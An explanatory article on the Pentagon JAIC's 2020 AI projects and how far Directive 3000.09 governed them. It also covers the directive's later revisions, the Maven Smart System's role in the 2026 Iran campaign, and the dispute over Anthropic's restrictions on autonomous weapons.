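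The strength of the duty would depend on the contract's wording, which apparently has not been published. A sentence requiring the contractor to "follow the DoD AI principles" would be nearly impossible to enforce, because the company could always argue that its judgment had been "appropriate". An inspector could check more specific requirements. The contract could apply "traceable" by requiring Booz Allen to hand over a record of where every training message came from, "reliable" by setting the share of test messages from which a fire support tool must extract the correct location, and "governable" by requiring a working off switch. Boyd's description was closer to the vague version. He said the JAIC would view its work "in the lens of how it meets the ethical principles".

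The JAIC did have people who could make such judgments. It had an ethics team led by a professional ethicist, and FedScoop reported that it was trying out "responsible AI champions" to make sure its product teams raised ethical questions. But the center's testers were still inventing methods in October 2021, after the order's first year had ended, so in 2020 a contract officer would have had little to cite as the accepted test of a reliable military AI system.

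The payment terms also limited what the government could do about a breach. HigherGov lists the order as "cost plus award fee", meaning the government repays the company's allowable costs and adds a fee that depends partly on its rating of the work. This is a sensible way to buy research, because the cost of an experiment is hard to predict. But a company that delivered a poorly documented model would normally still recover most of its costs. The government could have reduced the fee, ordered the work redone, declined to renew the contract or, in a serious case, ended it. Booz Allen would have had to copy the requirement into its agreement with a subcontractor for any of these penalties to apply to that company.

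Only the government could have used these remedies. Neither a civilian nor a soldier injured by a badly aimed strike would have had a claim under the clause. The clause also could not control the government's own conduct. The "responsible" principle is mainly about the department's personnel, and a contract with a consulting firm cannot oblige a commander to use good judgment. Mulchandani cited the Pentagon's ethical guidelines as a reason for technology companies to trust its work on AI. The clause gave that claim some support where it concerned how contractors built the software, but limits on how the armed forces used it had to come from other sources, chiefly the laws of war and Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons.

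## Were the center's warfighting projects lethal?

Pentagon officials introduced the word "lethality" themselves. In December 2019, Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, told Defense News that the department was "ready to start our first lethality project next year" in targeting. Atherton, who reported the remark in January 2020, wrote that the JAIC was still working out whether this would be a robot, a sensor system or logistics software. C4ISRNET ran Atherton's article under the headline *Pentagon will start figuring out AI for lethality in 2020*, but the web address of another copy has 2021. Since Deasy spoke in 2019, "next year" most naturally means 2020, though he may have meant fiscal year 2021, which began in October 2020.

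Arlo Abrahamson, the JAIC's spokesman, gave Atherton a list of planned work that included "deliberate and dynamic targeting solutions", meaning help with strikes planned in advance and with targets that appear during a fight. He said the center wanted AI to "help manage information so humans can make decisions safely and quickly in battle".

Jack Shanahan was more direct, saying at CSIS's online event *AI, Defense, and Intelligence* on 29 May 2020 that the JAIC's products would become part of the kill chain. FedScoop wrote that the center would not turn immediately to "killer robots".

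On 8 July, according to Breaking Defense, a reporter asked Mulchandani whether Shanahan had said, shortly before retiring, that the military was about to field-test its first "lethal" AI. The origin of that remark is unclear. FedScoop's account of the May talk includes nothing so specific, and the reporter may have been thinking of Deasy's "first lethality project".

Mulchandani agreed that many of the JAIC's products would go into weapon systems, but said that "right now" none of them would be autonomous weapons. He said the center was "still governed by 3000.09", the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. VentureBeat quoted him calling killer robots "such an outer edge case" and saying the JAIC was "nowhere near it" in hardware, software or algorithms. The unnamed project about to enter testing would involve "operators, human in the loop, human control".

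The reporter had asked about lethality, but Mulchandani mostly answered about autonomy, which is a separate property. A rifle is lethal without any autonomy, and a drone that flies itself may only be looking for flood survivors. Press interpretations of his answer differed. VentureBeat reported that one of the JAIC's "first lethal AI projects" was entering testing. Breaking Defense wrote that the fire support software was lethal "in the buzzwordy way the modern Pentagon uses the term".

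### Three meanings of "lethal"

In that Pentagon usage, anything that makes a force better at fighting adds to its lethality. The Fire Support Cognitive Assistant, which was to sort requests for artillery and air support, would add to lethality if it worked. So would the JAIC's maintenance software, because a unit with more working helicopters fights better. But Deasy did not call the maintenance software a lethality project, although it was already running when he spoke. He used the word for targeting, so he must have meant something closer to the use of weapons.

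A narrower test is whether the software contributes to a decision to kill. The assistant clearly would, since an officer would order fire partly based on its ranked list. A radio also contributes to such decisions without being called lethal AI. But unlike a radio, which passes on each message unchanged, the assistant would condense the messages and affect which ones the officer reads first.

In the narrowest sense, a lethal AI system chooses and attacks targets itself. As Mulchandani described it, the assistant would not have done this. Troops in the field would name the target in their message, and an officer would decide whether to fire. The assistant is also less worrying than software that finds targets, as Project Maven's did in drone video, because the troops would already have identified the target.

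On 8 July, Mulchandani made clear that the center's software would not kill by itself. He conceded only indirectly that it would help people kill, when he said that products would "go into weapons systems".

### What Directive 3000.09 required

The policy he cited was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which had received only administrative changes by 2020. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after a person has switched it on, even if a person supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, but its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot.

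Under the directive, three kinds of weapon needed only the department's ordinary approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- autonomous weapons that a person supervises and that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack, as long as they do not select people as targets
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

Any other autonomous weapon needed approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first before formal development and again before troops received it. They would check, among other things, that the weapon would stop or ask for instructions if it couldn't finish its attack within the time the commander intended, that there were plans for realistic testing, and that lawyers had reviewed it. If the military need was urgent, the deputy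 secretary could waive everything except the legal review.

The directive therefore banned no class of weapon. It allowed even a machine that sought out and attacked people without supervision, if the three officials approved it and it complied with the law of war.

The directive's general standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". A commander who sends a weapon into an area that holds only enemy tanks might meet the standard without approving each shot. "Human in the loop" is stricter, because a person has to act before the system's output has any effect.

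In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said he thought current policy required a person in any decision to use lethal force against another human. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that no such policy existed. Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) was still correcting Pentagon officials who cited such a requirement.

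Mulchandani's promise of a human in the loop thus went further than the directive. He is not on record as saying that the directive required one, but he mentioned both in the same answer, and a listener could easily have thought that it did. His promise described the design of one product and did not stop the department from later building a different version and sending it through the review.

### Whether the directive covered the center's software

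The directive probably did not apply to the Fire Support Cognitive Assistant. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lists pointing out and prioritizing targets, which is close to what the assistant would do. But the definition begins with "a weapon system", a term the 2012 directive never defines, and a program that shows text to an officer does not launch or guide anything. The directive's rule for semi-autonomous weapons mentions platforms, munitions and subcomponents. This suggests that the directive would have covered the assistant if the Army had built it into the system that aims the guns, but not while it ran as a separate program beside the chat windows.

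The assistant would not have needed senior review in either case. Whether the directive covered it would still have mattered, because the directive requires realistic tests against an adaptive enemy and displays that trained operators can readily understand. Jane Pinelis, the head of testing, seems to have thought that the JAIC's projects were not yet close to falling under the directive. She said in September that "should we start approaching 3000.09," the center had people who would raise their hands, according to Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s JAIC Says It’s Prioritizing Ethics In Its AI-Driven Pursuits*. If the assistant fell outside the directive, Mulchandani had reassured reporters by citing a policy that placed no limits on his best-known combat tool.

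Smart Sensor, the JAIC's project to put AI on board MQ-9 drones, was a harder case because the MQ-9 can carry missiles. Colonel Brad Boyd, the head of warfighting, said at the same September briefing that the computing pod would allow "autonomous tracking of whatever you want in the battlefield, theoretically". If a drone lost contact with its ground station, it could keep watching its targets until the link came back. The directive allowed this, but it barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft from selecting and attacking new targets while the link was down.

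Software that can follow a vehicle without help already performs one function of an autonomous weapon, so "nowhere near it" was too strong if it covered this project. Closing the remaining gap would have required both permission and tracking reliable enough to aim a missile.

Mulchandani also told reporters in September that no lethal autonomous weapon systems were "being deployed or fielded". This is true only if the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" excludes defensive weapons such as the Navy's Phalanx gun, which has been in service since 1980 and can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. Countries have not agreed on a definition of the term for international talks (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

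### The revisions of 2023 and 2026

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the earlier text that January. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and still did not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting in 2012, noted for the Washington research institute CNAS (2023) that the phrase about appropriate human judgment had not changed. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for leaving the phrase ambiguous.

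Some of the smaller changes are relevant to software like the JAIC's. The new text expressly excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", which strengthens the case that a separate message sorter is exempt. It requires AI in weapons to follow the 2020 ethical principles, and it creates a working group to advise on which weapons need senior review. A type of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not count as a "specific target group", so a weapon that an operator sets to attack any tank of that model does not qualify as semi-autonomous.

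The definition of target selection changed too. In 2012 it meant determining that a target "is to be engaged", so software that merely proposed a target had not selected it. In 2023 it became the "identification" of a target for engagement, which software can arguably do before any person decides. However, the revised directive still lets semi-autonomous weapons identify "potential targets", so the drafters probably did not mean to reclassify recommendation software.

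According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, and there is no known announcement that the department met it. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the software linking sensors to weapons should itself count as a weapon system. On that view, the Fire Support Cognitive Assistant would have been part of a weapon system.

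Some in Congress are moving the same way. Vincent (2026) reported that a senator had asked the department how the update would guard against the risks of AI targeting recommendations. The House markup of the annual defense bill would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That wording would cover the assistant whether or not it is considered a weapon.

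### Objections to the official answer

The argument at the July briefing was mostly between reporters and officials. Breaking Defense mentioned that privacy advocates and peace activists were skeptical of the Pentagon, but did not name or quote any of them.

Even when an operator makes the final decision, software may have shaped the information they see, for example if the assistant buries an urgent message. Mulchandani replied that there would still be "a human sitting in front of a screen". This addresses the concern that the machine will fire, but not the concern about what the human sees. His stronger point was that people watching a dozen chat windows also miss messages, but no public test shows that the software missed fewer.

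Shanahan's idea of "algorithmic warfare" assumed that combat would move faster than people could make decisions, according to VentureBeat. If he was right, people could keep pace with the system only by checking its recommendations less carefully. The software can save officers time on sorting, and its defenders usually say this leaves more time for judgment, but a commander under pressure may prefer to use that time to attack more targets.

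Shanahan said in May 2020 that some NATO members suspected American AI work of focusing too much on lethal weapons and preferred lower-risk uses such as maintenance and disaster relief. He had little sympathy for the more cautious allies, and had warned in January that some European countries could become "immobilized by debates about regulation and the ethics" of military AI. He did not name the suspicious members, so it is hard to know how widespread the suspicion was or whether it concerned autonomous weapons or decision support. The suspicion did not last everywhere, since NATO allies now use the Pentagon's main targeting software.

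### Targeting in the Iran campaign

That software is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. It marks possible targets in drone and satellite images, ranks the weapons that could hit them and lets a user order the strike from the same screen. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. In AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that under Army doctrine, one fire support coordination cell is expected to handle 13 or 14 targets a day, whereas the Iran campaign handled "more than 1,000 a day, I mean 13,000 in 38 days". The 13,000 total averages about 340 a day, not 1,000. He was also comparing a single cell with a whole campaign. About 25 cells working at the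 doctrinal rate could have handled 340 targets a day, so the totals alone don't show that anyone rushed.

Staffing figures are more troubling. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That keeps a system out of the directive's autonomous category, but it doesn't guarantee that the person has time to judge. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, recounts that an Army corps had used the system in exercises to do with 20 people what took 2,000 in 2003. Much of the reduction was probably in clerical work. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalled that before such tools staff spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If that estimate fits the 2003 team, its analysis was the work of 60 people, so 20 people handling the same number of targets have at most a third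 as much time to analyze each one, even if the software does all the collecting. The estimate is rough, and better displays may make up for some of the lost time. A better test would be how long officers spent on each target in Iran and how often they rejected a recommendation, but the department has apparently not published either figure.

The Pentagon's newer Agent Network uses AI agents to scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, it "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Mulchandani gave nearly the same assurance in 2020. The department was less willing to put such a limit in a contract. Anthropic had already accepted decision support in targeting, since its model Claude supplied the Maven Smart System's language functions.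 In early 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk because it refused to replace its restrictions on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance with permission for "any lawful use". The Pentagon may have objected only to a supplier limiting military policy, so the dispute does not prove that it planned to put Claude in such a weapon. But "any lawful use" could include fully autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 permits those that pass review.
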